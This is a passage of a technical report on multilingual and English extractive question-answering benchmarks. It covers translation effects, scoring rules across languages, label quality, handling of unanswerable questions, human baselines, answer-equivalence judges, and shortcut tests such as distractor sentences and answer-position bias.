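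*Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022) examines ways to predict a model's score in a language without using a test set in that language. One method was to machine-translate the English test set and use the model's score on the translation. For XQuAD, this was more accurate than two statistical models built for the purpose, which is unsurprising because XQuAD is itself a translation from English. For the simplified version of TyDi QA, it was hardly better than assuming an average score. This suggests that a translated test is a poor guide to how a system will handle questions that people write in their own language, though differences in articles and annotators may also have contributed to the weaker result.

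Translated benchmarks also inherit leaks. Language models learn from web text, which may include published test questions. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite studies that found signs of such leaks for XQuAD in nine of ten models. They also cite a study in which models that had seen the English version of a test scored too high on its translations as well. Methods for detecting leaks often disagree, so these counts are uncertain.

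Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre recommend three ways to make the English part of a benchmark comparable with the rest:

- Write original questions in every language.
- Write the questions in a language other than English and translate them into English and the remaining languages, so that the English version is a translation too.
- If the original is English, translate whole documents instead of separate sentences.

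### Choosing the languages

Results on ten closely related languages are weak evidence about the world's other languages, so Clark and colleagues chose languages for TyDi QA that differ in how they express meaning. Its 11 languages come from nine families, and only English, Russian and Bengali share a family. By contrast, six of XQuAD's 11 languages (English, Spanish, German, Greek, Russian and Hindi) are Indo-European, as are four of MLQA's seven. MLQA's method also requires languages with a large Wikipedia.

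The languages in TyDi QA differ in several ways that matter to a reading system:

- **Word forms.** A Finnish noun has about 140 forms and a verb about 260. Thai words hardly change.
- **Spaces.** Thai and Japanese do not put spaces between words.
- **Pronouns.** Speakers of Japanese, Korean and several other languages often leave out "he" or "it", so a system has to work out who did something.
- **Available data.** Japanese and Arabic have plenty of text with English translations for systems to learn from, but Bengali and Kiswahili have little.

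Riley and colleagues also chose some related languages for TyDi QA-WANA. It includes Turkish and Azerbaijani, which are mutually intelligible, and Farsi and Tajik, which are too but use different alphabets. This lets researchers test whether training on one language helps with a related one.

### When the same word looks different

Matching words between a question and a passage is easy in English because most words keep their form. In Russian, word endings depend on the grammar of the sentence. A Russian question in TyDi QA about how far Uranus is from Earth uses *Uran* and *Zemli*, while the passage giving the distance between them uses *Uranom* and *Zemlyoy*. A program that looks for identical words finds neither name in the passage.

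Compound words also make it harder to match a Finnish question to its passage. The question "Who invented the days of the week?" is *Kuka keksi viikonpäivät?*, and the passage says that the seven-day week (*seitsenpäiväinen viikko*) probably comes from Babylonia. The question joins "week" and "days" into one word, while the passage joins "day" to "seven" and leaves "week" separate. The word for "week" also loses a *k* inside the compound. As a result, the Finnish sentences have no word in common, although "week" appears in both English versions.

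Arabic spelling also varies. One question has a different spelling of Mozart's name from the article that answers it, and both spellings are correct. Another has the name "AbdulSalam" as one word, while the article has it as two.

Some of the low lexical overlap that Clark and colleagues measured outside English therefore comes from grammar and spelling, not only from the question writers not having seen the answer. A developer who tests only in English may overlook how much a system depends on matching identical words.

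### Marking and scoring spans without English words

SQuAD's scoring program splits text into words at spaces, and the only articles it removes are "a", "an" and "the". For MLQA, Lewis and colleagues also removed Spanish, German and Vietnamese articles and the punctuation marks of other scripts, and they split Chinese text into units with a special method.

Korean needed a larger change, because it attaches particles and endings to words. In KorQuAD, the reference answer to one question is *5일간* ("for 5 days"), and a system might return *5일* ("5 days"). In English, two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.8, but in Korean the answers are two different single words, so F1 by words is 0. Lim and colleagues compared characters instead, which gives 0.8 again. They also told annotators to mark answers by morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, so that a span could end inside a word.

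Counting characters has its own weakness, because the standard calculation ignores their order. Park and colleagues give the example of a system that returns *한국의 위인들* ("great people in Korea") when the answer is *국한된 범위* ("limited scope"). The phrases share three characters, so the system scores 54.55 out of 100. KLUE-MRC therefore uses ROUGE-W, which counts only the longest unbroken run of shared characters. Here that run is one character, and the score is 15.38.

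Thai and Japanese are written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats a whole phrase as one word. Clark and colleagues left both languages out of the simplified version of TyDi QA because the lack of spaces breaks some existing tools.

In its main task, TyDi QA records answers as byte positions, so scoring doesn't depend on how the text is split into words. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and the scoring program compares the bytes in the system's answer with those in the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is *Ураном* (*Uranom*) and a system returns only its first four letters. Comparing words would give an F1 of 0. The full word takes up 12 bytes and the shorter span 8, so comparing bytes gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8.

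However, byte counts make lengths hard to compare across languages, because an English letter takes up one byte, a Russian letter two and a Telugu character three. The average minimal answer in TyDi QA is 57 bytes in English and 279 in Telugu, so the Telugu answers are almost five times as long in bytes but less than twice as long in characters.

### Questions in dialect, articles in Standard Arabic

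The Arabic questions in TyDi QA-WANA are in four dialects, but the articles are all in Modern Standard Arabic, a mainly written variety that people generally do not speak as their first language. The questions therefore differ from the articles in vocabulary and grammar, as real questions do when Arabic speakers type the way they talk. Riley and colleagues note that earlier cross-language benchmarks do not test this difference.

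On the answerable development questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 53.3 in Egyptian, 51.0 in Jordanian and 49.4 in Iraqi Arabic, but only 17.2 in Algerian. The dialect may be the cause, but the Algerian answers are also the longest, and a different group of annotators marked them. If length were the only cause, many of the model's spans would probably be partly correct, yet partial credit raised its overall Algerian score by only 1.6 points, compared with 7.6 in Jordanian. To find out how much the dialect matters, a builder could ask Algerian speakers to rewrite the same questions in Standard Arabic and test the model again.

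## Checking the labels and setting the scoring rules

A system can lose points for a good answer if the reference answer is wrong or is only one of several correct answers. A few such reference answers do little harm in a large training set, so builders usually collect one answer per training question and several for each development and test question. SQuAD has at least three answers for each of these development and test questions, TyDi QA has three and Natural Questions has five.

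### Several reference answers

Additional reference answers have a large effect on scores. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) scored three systems on SQuAD's development set, both against a single reference answer and against all of them (three on average, and up to six). Luke led SQuAD's public ranking at the time, and XLNet was second.

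| System | F1, one reference | F1, all references |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 |

Each system gained about 7.5 points without changing any of its answers. More than half of XLNet's and Luke's apparent errors against a single reference therefore came from wording or span boundaries that another annotator had also chosen.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose five annotations per question because five annotators together are much more reliable than one and the cost was still manageable. At 80 seconds each, five annotations for each of the 15,672 development and test questions take about 1,740 hours.

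Trischler and colleagues tried to find a single best answer to each NewsQA question. On average, 2.73 crowdworkers marked an answer to each question, and for 43.2% of the questions, no two of them agreed. A new group of workers then saw the competing answers to these questions and picked the best or rejected them all. This raised the share of questions on which at least two workers agreed to 86.0%. When people later took the test, their scores on questions that had needed this extra step differed by only 1.4 F1 points from their scores on the others. The drawback of keeping one answer is that "1996" and "in 1996" can both be right, but only one of them will match.

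### Are the marked answers correct?

To check the labels in Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues drew 139 questions for which an annotator had marked a long answer. Four of the researchers, who had also written the annotation guide, separately judged each marked passage as an answer to its question, then met to settle their disagreements. They repeated the procedure for short answers.

| Judgement | Long answers | Short answers |
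|---|---|---|
| Clearly correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

An answer was debatable if one reasonable person could accept it and another could reasonably doubt it. The researchers consider such answers useful and count them as acceptable, which makes 90% of long answers and 84% of short ones acceptable. A stricter reader might accept only the short answers that were beyond doubt, which were about half. With a sample of 139, the 90% figure is also uncertain by about five points in either direction.

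This check doesn't cover answers that annotators missed, so the researchers asked 24 more people to annotate each of the 139 questions. For 122 questions, at least 40% of the 25 annotators found a long answer, and the experts judged only 8 of the original answers wrong. For the other 17, where most annotators found nothing, 6 were wrong. The paper prints this count as 11 of 17, but its percentages fit 6. The number of people who find an answer is therefore a good sign of whether it is right.

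The 25 annotations also show how much correct answers vary. The most common long answer to each question accounts for 83% of the long answers marked, and the two most common account for 96%. For short answers, the most common accounts for 64% and the three most common for 90%. The answers varied most for the question about blood leaving the right ventricle, which had 11 different answers.

Clark and colleagues report that 92% of the passages and 93% of the minimal answers were correct in the expert check of 200 Finnish and Russian questions from TyDi QA, compared with 85% of the NULL labels. Several of the wrong minimal answers were dates. One Russian question asks when the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi won his first title. Two annotators correctly marked 1997, and one marked 2001, which stood out in a long list of years.

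These figures are not directly comparable with those for Natural Questions, because the experts and their standards differed. A separate group of annotators had reviewed the development and test answers in every language except Finnish and Kiswahili and rejected the obviously wrong ones. The Finnish labels may therefore be worse than most of the others.

### Voting on whether there is an answer

Annotators often disagree about whether a text answers the question. If a scoring program accepted NULL whenever any annotator had chosen it, a system could gain points by abstaining on every doubtful question. TyDi QA and TyDi QA-WANA prevent this with a vote among the three annotators.

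Riley and colleagues give a Turkish example that asks how many types of acids there are. The article says that acids fall into two main groups. Two annotators marked *iki* ("two"), and the third chose NULL. The scoring works as follows:

1. Count the NULL labels. There is only one, so the question counts as answerable.
2. Discard that label. The two spans that say *iki* remain as reference answers.
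3. Compare the system's answer with them. *Iki* scores 1 and NULL scores 0. *Iki grupta* ("in two groups") gets partial credit. It is 10 bytes long and 3 of them are correct, so precision is 0.3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.46.

The vote can also discard a wrong answer. An Azerbaijani question asks when Ukraine adopted its first constitution. Two annotators found no answer, but the third marked 28 June, which the article gives as the date of Constitution Day. The program discards the date, so a system that gives it scores 0 and one that abstains scores 1.

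Natural Questions has a lower threshold, since two out of five annotators are enough to make a question answerable. The difference matters for doubtful questions. If a share *p* of all annotators would mark an answer, the chance that at least two of five do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

When *p* is 0.4, the chance that at least two of five annotators mark an answer is 66%, while the chance that at least two of three do is only 35%. A question that 40% of people consider answerable would usually count as answerable in Natural Questions and as unanswerable in TyDi QA. TyDi QA's check supports a lower threshold, because every wrong NULL label it found came from an annotator who had missed an answer. But a lower threshold also lets in more wrong answers that two careless annotators both mark.

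### Scoring a system that never answers

After settling which questions have answers, builders have to decide how much a correct NULL is worth. Some benchmarks give it full marks and average over all questions. Others count only the answers, and calculate precision and recall for the whole test set:

- Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the answerable questions that it answers correctly.

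A correct NULL doesn't raise precision or recall, but it avoids a wrong answer that would lower precision. The table gives the scores under both methods for three invented systems on a test of 100 questions, 40 of which have answers. For simplicity, each answer is either right or wrong.

| System | Answers given | Correct answers | Correct NULLs | Average per question | F1 over the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
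| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Always answers | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 43 |
| Answers selectively | 45 | 28 | 48 | 76 | 66 |

Both methods rank the selective system first, but they order the other two differently. The average ranks a system that never answers above one that finds three quarters of the available answers.

SQuAD 2.0 averages the scores of individual questions. Of its 8,862 test questions, 4,332 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9. TyDi QA (Clark et al.) and Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski et al.) instead use F1 calculated over the whole test, so the same program would score zero on them.

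Riley and colleagues kept TyDi QA's vote for TyDi QA-WANA but replaced its F1 with an average of per-question scores. This is why, in four language varieties, Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to do worse than a program that always abstains, though that comparison used the shares of unanswerable questions in the whole dataset. Riley and colleagues report the overall score and the separate scores on answerable and unanswerable questions. Because the overall score is a weighted average of the other two, the share of unanswerable questions in the development set can be worked out from them. The following comparison uses these development-set shares, which were calculated for this report.

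| Language variety | Unanswerable, whole dataset | Unanswerable, development set (calculated) | F1, Gemini 1.5 Pro | F1, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 69.6% | 78% | 48.2 | 48.9 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 66.2% | 70% | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Armenian | 76.7% | 78% | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| Tajik | 82.7% | 86% | 74.2 | 67.1 |
| Farsi | 47.9% | 14% | 41.9 | 48.3 |

In the first four varieties, a program that always abstained would have beaten both models, and the same is true on the test set. The published shares of unanswerable questions can mislead. In Farsi, for example, only about 15 of the 105 development questions are unanswerable, so the program would score 14, not the 48 that the published share implies.

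The two models were still more useful than a program that always abstains. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 64.0 on the answerable Tajik questions and 38.7 on the Armenian ones. It scored lower than that program overall because it also answered many questions it should have left unanswered, including about 42% of the unanswerable Algerian ones. Riley and colleagues recommend reporting the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which makes this pattern visible. Builders who want a single number should at least publish it alongside the score of a program that always abstains.

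### Human scores

Benchmark builders usually report a human score as a target for systems, but the score depends heavily on how they measure it. The table gives F1 for span answers.

| Questions | Who answered | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.0, test set | One crowdworker per question, scored against the others | 86.8 |
| SQuAD 1.0, development set | The same | 90.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1, test set | Not explained in the 2018 paper | 91.2 |
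| SQuAD, 1,000 development questions | Four people recruited by Trischler and colleagues | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, test set | Majority vote among 4.8 crowdworkers on average | 89.5 |
| TyDi QA, minimal answers | One annotator, scored against the other two | 70.1 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | One annotator, scored against five others | 57.5 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Twenty annotators combined, scored against the same five | 75.7 |

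For the original SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as the human prediction and the remaining answers as references, which gave a human score of 86.8 on the test set. Their 2018 paper lists 91.2 for version 1.1 without explaining the difference, though it says that measuring a single person probably underestimates human accuracy.

The four newcomers' score of 80.7 comes from development questions, so the comparable crowdworker score is 90.5. The gap of almost 10 points probably arose because the crowdworkers had all followed SQuAD's instructions for marking answers, while the newcomers may have marked more or less text. The best published system at the time scored 77.8, about 13 points below the crowdworkers and 3 below the newcomers.

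For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new workers, recommended spending a minute on each question and took the majority answer. They broke ties by preferring an answer to no answer, and then a shorter answer to a longer one. A majority vote removes individual slips, so the resulting human score is closer to what a careful group could achieve than to one reader's performance.

HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires information from two Wikipedia pages, uses a more generous method for one part of the task, marking the supporting sentences. Each question had four annotations, and the one that scored highest against the other three served as the prediction. Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that nobody may be able to reach such a score, because the references are not chosen this way when a system takes the test.

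Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead turned annotations from several people into what they call a super-annotator. They used 5 of each question's 25 annotations as references and combined the other 20 into one prediction. If fewer than 8 of the 20 people had marked an answer, the prediction was NULL. Otherwise, it was the most common answer. On long answers, the super-annotator had a precision of 90.0, a recall of 84.6 and an F1 of 87.2, compared with an F1 of 73.4 for one person.

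The combined annotator does better because it reflects what most people would mark. Suppose that 40% of annotators would mark a certain passage and the others would choose NULL. As calculated above, the question then counts as answerable 66% of the time, so the combined annotator can always give the passage and be right that often. A single annotator gives the passage 40% of the time and NULL 60% of the time, and is right only 0.4 × 66% + 0.6 × 34%, or 47%, of the time.

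A trained system can gain the same advantage, because it learns from the labels of many annotators. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that, if annotators disagree only about whether to mark one passage, a system should give that passage whenever it expects at least 31% of them to mark it. A system could therefore outscore a single person on Natural Questions without understanding the text better, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat 87.2 as the practical upper limit. Clark and colleagues had only three annotations per question for TyDi QA, so they could not do the same, and they call their score of 70.1 a "lesser" estimate of human performance.

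### Models that write out their answers

Most of these scoring rules were written when systems returned start and end positions. Language models write text, so they can lose points in new ways. If a model answers a SQuAD question with "The answer is gravity" instead of "gravity", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.5. The usual fix is to ask the model for only the answer and show it an example.

TyDi QA-WANA compares positions. Riley and colleagues recovered them by taking the first place where the answer's words occur, which can penalise a correct answer. If the model answers "1318" and the article mentions that year earlier in another context, the program uses the wrong position and gives a score of 0. SQuAD's program compares only the words, so it avoids this problem, but it gives full marks to a system that finds the right words in an irrelevant sentence.

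The Gemini models also sometimes wrote "I can't find an answer to this question", in English or in the language of the question, instead of "no answer". To avoid counting these replies as wrong, Riley and colleagues had the same model judge whether its reply meant there was no answer. They did this only when the reply was not in the article and was not one of the permitted responses. They report that this check worked very well.

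Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, scored 24 language models on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, among other benchmarks. For each question they kept, they wrote a list of acceptable answers. For example, one DROP question asks how many scoring drives took place in the first half of a football game. The reference answer is "1", but they also accepted "one", "1 scoring drive" and "one scoring drive". Such lists are accurate but slow to write, so they wrote them for only a few hundred questions. To score the models on the original, uncorrected benchmarks, they had GPT-4o decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference.

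### Accepting equivalent answers

Bulian and colleagues worked out a definition for deciding when an answer deserves credit even though its words differ from the reference. Taking the question and the passage into account, a system's answer is acceptable in place of the reference answer if it meets two conditions:

- It leaves out no relevant information that the reference contains.
- It adds no misleading or excessive information.

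A longer answer with a useful detail can replace a shorter reference, but the shorter one may not be good enough to replace the longer one. F1 gives the same score whichever one is the reference. F1 can also be badly wrong, as these examples from SQuAD show.

| Question (shortened) | Reference answer | System's answer | F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
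| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.8 | Yes |
| What is typical of the weather in Southern California, apart from sunny days? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.7 | No |
| How do people think that NP and co-NP, two classes of problems, are related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.8 | No |

Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of answers that did not exactly match a reference. The raters considered 55% of these answers equivalent to the reference, and two raters judging the same answer agreed 92% of the time. Among answers that shared at least some words with the reference, about the same proportion were acceptable at low and high F1 scores. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 is therefore not twice as good as one with an F1 of 0.3, and in most cases an answer is either acceptable or not.

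They then used these judgements to rescore the three systems on SQuAD's development set. The last column counts an answer as correct if it matches a reference or the raters accepted it.

| System | Exact match | F1 | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

F1 was about 2 points too low for all three systems, and exact match was 7 to 12 points too low. LUKE led XLNet by 1.2 points on exact match and 0.8 on F1, but the raters put its lead at only 0.1, which is within the margin of error. The order of the top two systems in SQuAD's ranking therefore probably reflected how closely each followed the annotators' habits rather than how well it understood the text.

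People cannot judge every answer from every new system, so Bulian and colleagues trained a version of BERT, called BEM, to predict whether a rater would accept an answer, given the question and the reference. Its predictions matched the raters' judgments about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for a rule that accepts any answer with an F1 of at least 0.5. BEM scores also depend less on the number of references. With one reference instead of all of them, the systems lost about 4 points on BEM and 7.5 on F1.

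Because BEM's training data contained only answers copied from a text, it tends to accept answers with additional details, such as a more precise date, even when a model has made up those details. This weakness matters more for today's models.

Newer work uses large language models to score answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as judges on four extractive datasets. The judges' scores were higher than both the exact match and F1 scores. Judging every answer gave nearly the same result as judging only those that failed exact match, so a builder can accept exact matches automatically and skip most of the judging when a system is strong.

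A judge that is too lenient also raises scores, so higher scores alone do not show that a judge is accurate. Builders can check a judge by having people label a few hundred answers. Bulian and colleagues did this with 300 answers to questions from Natural Questions and found that BEM was right 87% of the time. Builders also have to name the judge and its version when they report a score, because another judge may give a different score.

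### Searching a finished benchmark for errors

An equivalence judge cannot fix a nonsensical question or a wrong reference answer. Vendrow and colleagues looked for such faults in 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading language models of January 2025 and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the reference answer if it was the only fault, and removed the question if it was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

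| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed | Answer corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 184 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 164 |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 209 |

They removed 34% of the SQuAD 2.0 sample, a larger share than from either of the other two samples. Many of the removed questions were so open that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. Others came from workers who had to write unanswerable questions. One worker changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing SQuAD question to produce "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

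Only four questions, or 1.6%, were sound but had a wrong reference answer, so the 34% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Vendrow and colleagues wanted a test on which a perfect system could score 100%, so they also removed questions that a less strict builder would keep. But they did not inspect questions on which every model's answer matched the reference, so some faults must remain.

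The models made 56.2 errors on average on the original 250 questions and 9.9 on the 164 that remained after cleaning, so 82% of their apparent errors were due to the benchmark. The cleaned test also separates the models more clearly. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 errors each, and o3-mini made 35. The benchmark can therefore still measure real errors, though someone who looked only at the original scores might have concluded that all the remaining errors were faulty labels.

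*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, a 2026 audit of two datasets for translating English into formal logic, reports errors in about 42% of the examples. It corrected 275 examples from one dataset and 100 from the other, and the accuracy of leading models rose by 11 to 23 points. Translating into logic requires much more expertise than marking a span, so extractive benchmarks probably have fewer errors of this kind.

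*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents. The corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but got completely wrong. This method finds errors efficiently but does not measure how common they are in the rest of the benchmark, and the paper acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the reference answer but the reviewers could not prove the reference wrong, so they left the answer unchanged and listed it.

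To measure the error rate, a builder has to check a random sample of questions, including ones that every system gets right. If 10% of the labels in a sample of 200 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. That estimate is accurate enough to decide whether a full review is worthwhile. Reviewers can then start with the questions where strong models disagree with the reference answers.

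Reviewers make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues corrected a set of school mathematics questions and compared their corrections with those of another team, which had employed 14 experts. The teams disagreed on one of the 100 questions they had in common, because an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

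## Testing what the finished benchmark measures

A benchmark can have correct labels and fair scoring rules and still measure something other than reading. If every passage contains only one date, a system can answer all the "when" questions by returning that date. To find such shortcuts, researchers remove or change part of the benchmark and see how the score changes. Most of these tests need only an existing system and a program that alters the data, so builders can run them before release.

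### Removing the question or the passage

A reading test should require both the question and the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked whether benchmarks do by training systems on data with one of the two missing. To remove the question, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for three fill-in-the-blank tests. In Who-did-What, one of the three, a person's name is deleted from a news article and the system must find it in another article on the same event.

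| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

When the missing word was a preposition, the system did slightly better without the story, because the sentence around the gap is often enough to guess "in" or "with". Who-did-What questions have only 3.5 possible names on average, and a system can often pick the right one without seeing the question.

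SQuAD does well on this test for two reasons. Its answers are spans of the passage, so a system that sees only the question has almost no basis for an answer. Each paragraph also has about five questions, so a system that knew which phrases the workers had asked about, but not the question, would be right only about a fifth of the time. The passage-only system matched a reference answer exactly for 10.9% of questions, which suggests that the workers' choice of phrases was fairly predictable.

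Builders can also test how much of the passage a system needs. The Children's Book Test supplies 20 sentences, but for missing verbs one system scored 45.0% with only the last sentence and 48.8% with all 20. Kaushik and Lipton recommend that every paper introducing a benchmark report such results. They also suspect that authors have a reason not to report them, since a conference may be less likely to accept a dataset with unflattering results.

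### Matching words and answer types

A system may need both the question and the passage and still only match words. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a simple rule that chooses a phrase of the right type close to words from the question. One question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building work on palaces and churches in general, then lists examples with their dates in brackets. The rule finds the answer by taking the date next to the church's name, although the question seems to require combining the two sentences.

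To see how far this rule goes, they built a program that largely ignores word order:

1. It works out the expected type of answer from the question word, or from the noun after "what" or "which".
2. It rates how well each span of up to ten words fits that type.
3. It rates how many of the question's words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span.
4. It adds the two ratings and returns the span with the highest total.

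The program scored an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development set, 5 points more than the statistical model that SQuAD's builders published in 2016. On NewsQA it scored 37.6. Weissenborn and colleagues then built FastQA, a neural network that reads the passage in order and receives two signals for each word, indicating whether the word or a similar one occurs in the question. An early version scored 58.2 without these signals and 74.9 with them. The finished system scored 77.1 on SQuAD's test set, less than a point behind the best single system at the time.

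Weissenborn and colleagues also checked FastQA's answers by hand. The rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. In one of the errors, FastQA was asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature and returned the date of the record high, which comes earlier in the same sentence. They conclude that FastQA, and probably other systems of the time, had mostly learned this kind of matching. But an answer that fits the rule may also come from better reading, and FastQA's 20-point lead over the simple program shows that word order matters too.

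The rule works when a passage contains few phrases of the right type and the question repeats words from the text around the answer. Both are more likely in SQuAD, because its paragraphs are short and its question writers had seen the answers. Most of the lower score on NewsQA is probably because its articles are longer and its question writers saw only the headline and summary points. To make the rule fail, a builder can choose passages with several dates or names and ask writers for questions whose words also appear near a wrong date or name.

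### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether systems notice when a sentence resembles the question but does not answer it. They added a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs and left the question and the correct answer unchanged. They made each sentence in four steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their antonyms. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
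2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It turns the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

The main test ran each system on every approved version and kept the one that lowered its score the most. An easier test added one approved version chosen at random. The table gives F1 on 1,000 development questions for sixteen published systems and for crowdworkers.

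| Who answered | Original paragraph | Random misleading sentence | Most damaging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Adding one randomly chosen sentence gives a fairer comparison of systems and people than the main test. It lowered the systems' average score by about 29 points and the crowdworkers' score by 3. The crowdworkers lost more in the main test mainly because it counts the worst of up to five attempts at a question, and people make occasional mistakes anyway. When people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

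Systems coped better when the question repeated wording from the original paragraph. Of the questions that one version of BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it no longer answered correctly.

This test exposes a weakness of SQuAD 1.1 that the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 also address. A paragraph usually has only one sentence that resembles the question, so a system can pick the closest match without checking whether it answers the question.

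Training a system on misleading sentences may teach it to resist only the kind it has seen. When Jia and Liang added uncorrected misleading sentences to BiDAF's training data, its score on the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and it lost less than a point on the original questions. They then moved the misleading sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers. On this version the retrained system scored 39.2, barely better than the 34.3 of the ordinary one. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Builders who offer such sentences for training should therefore vary their position and content, and test on a pattern that the training data does not contain.

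### Where in the passage the answers are

Many systems predict the start and end positions of the answer, so they can learn where answers tend to be. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Look at the First Sentence* that the first sentence of the passage contains the answer to 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions (32%) and to 34% of its development questions. To see what a stronger imbalance would do, they trained BERT on only those 28,263 questions and compared it with BERT trained on a random sample of the same size and on the full training set. The table gives F1 on the development set.

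| Training questions | All answers | Answers in the first sentence | Answers in later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87,599 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| 28,263 at random | 85.1 | not reported | not reported |
| 28,263 with the answer in the first sentence | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |

BERT trained only on questions answered in the first sentence of the passage could hardly find answers anywhere else. But when trained on all of SQuAD's training set, it did equally well on questions answered in the first sentence and those answered later, so the imbalance between the two in SQuAD itself seems to do no harm.

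Ko and colleagues found the same weakness with other datasets. On Natural Questions, BERT scored 78.8 after training on all the questions, 56.8 after training on 40,000 questions with answers in the first sentence, and 49.6 after training on 40,000 with answers in later sentences. On NewsQA, the scores were 69.9, 28.0 and 56.2, with 17,000 questions in each smaller set. Part of these losses comes from having less training data.

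Builders can spread the answers more evenly, for example by asking question writers to cover the end of each passage as well as the beginning. Developers can also correct for uneven answer positions during training. In the best method Ko and colleagues tried, the system trains together with a simple model that uses only how often answers occur in each sentence. Since the simple model already supplies that information, the system gains little by learning it. This method raised BERT's F1 after training on first-sentence answers from 37.5 to 81.6. Ko and colleagues expect systems that write out their answers to be less sensitive to position, but they did not test any.

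A builder can count answer positions in a few minutes. The count is most useful when the benchmark uses whole articles that open with a summary. In TyDi QA, for example, a high share of Arabic answers are in the first passage.

### Questions and answers that recur in training

A test can also measure memory if its questions resemble those in the training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, studied three datasets that give a system a question without any accompanying text. One consists of questions from Natural Questions with answers of up to five words.

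A program first looked for test answers that also occur in the training set. Recurring questions are harder to detect because the wording usually differs slightly, so three experts looked for paraphrases by reading up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each of 1,000 test questions per dataset. One test question asks "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set contains the same question with "does" instead of "plays".

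| Dataset | Test questions that recur in training | Test answers that occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

The next table shows how much this matters for Natural Questions, measured by exact match.

| System | All questions | Question recurs | Only the answer recurs | Neither recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
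| Fusion-in-Decoder, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, answering from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller model, answering from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

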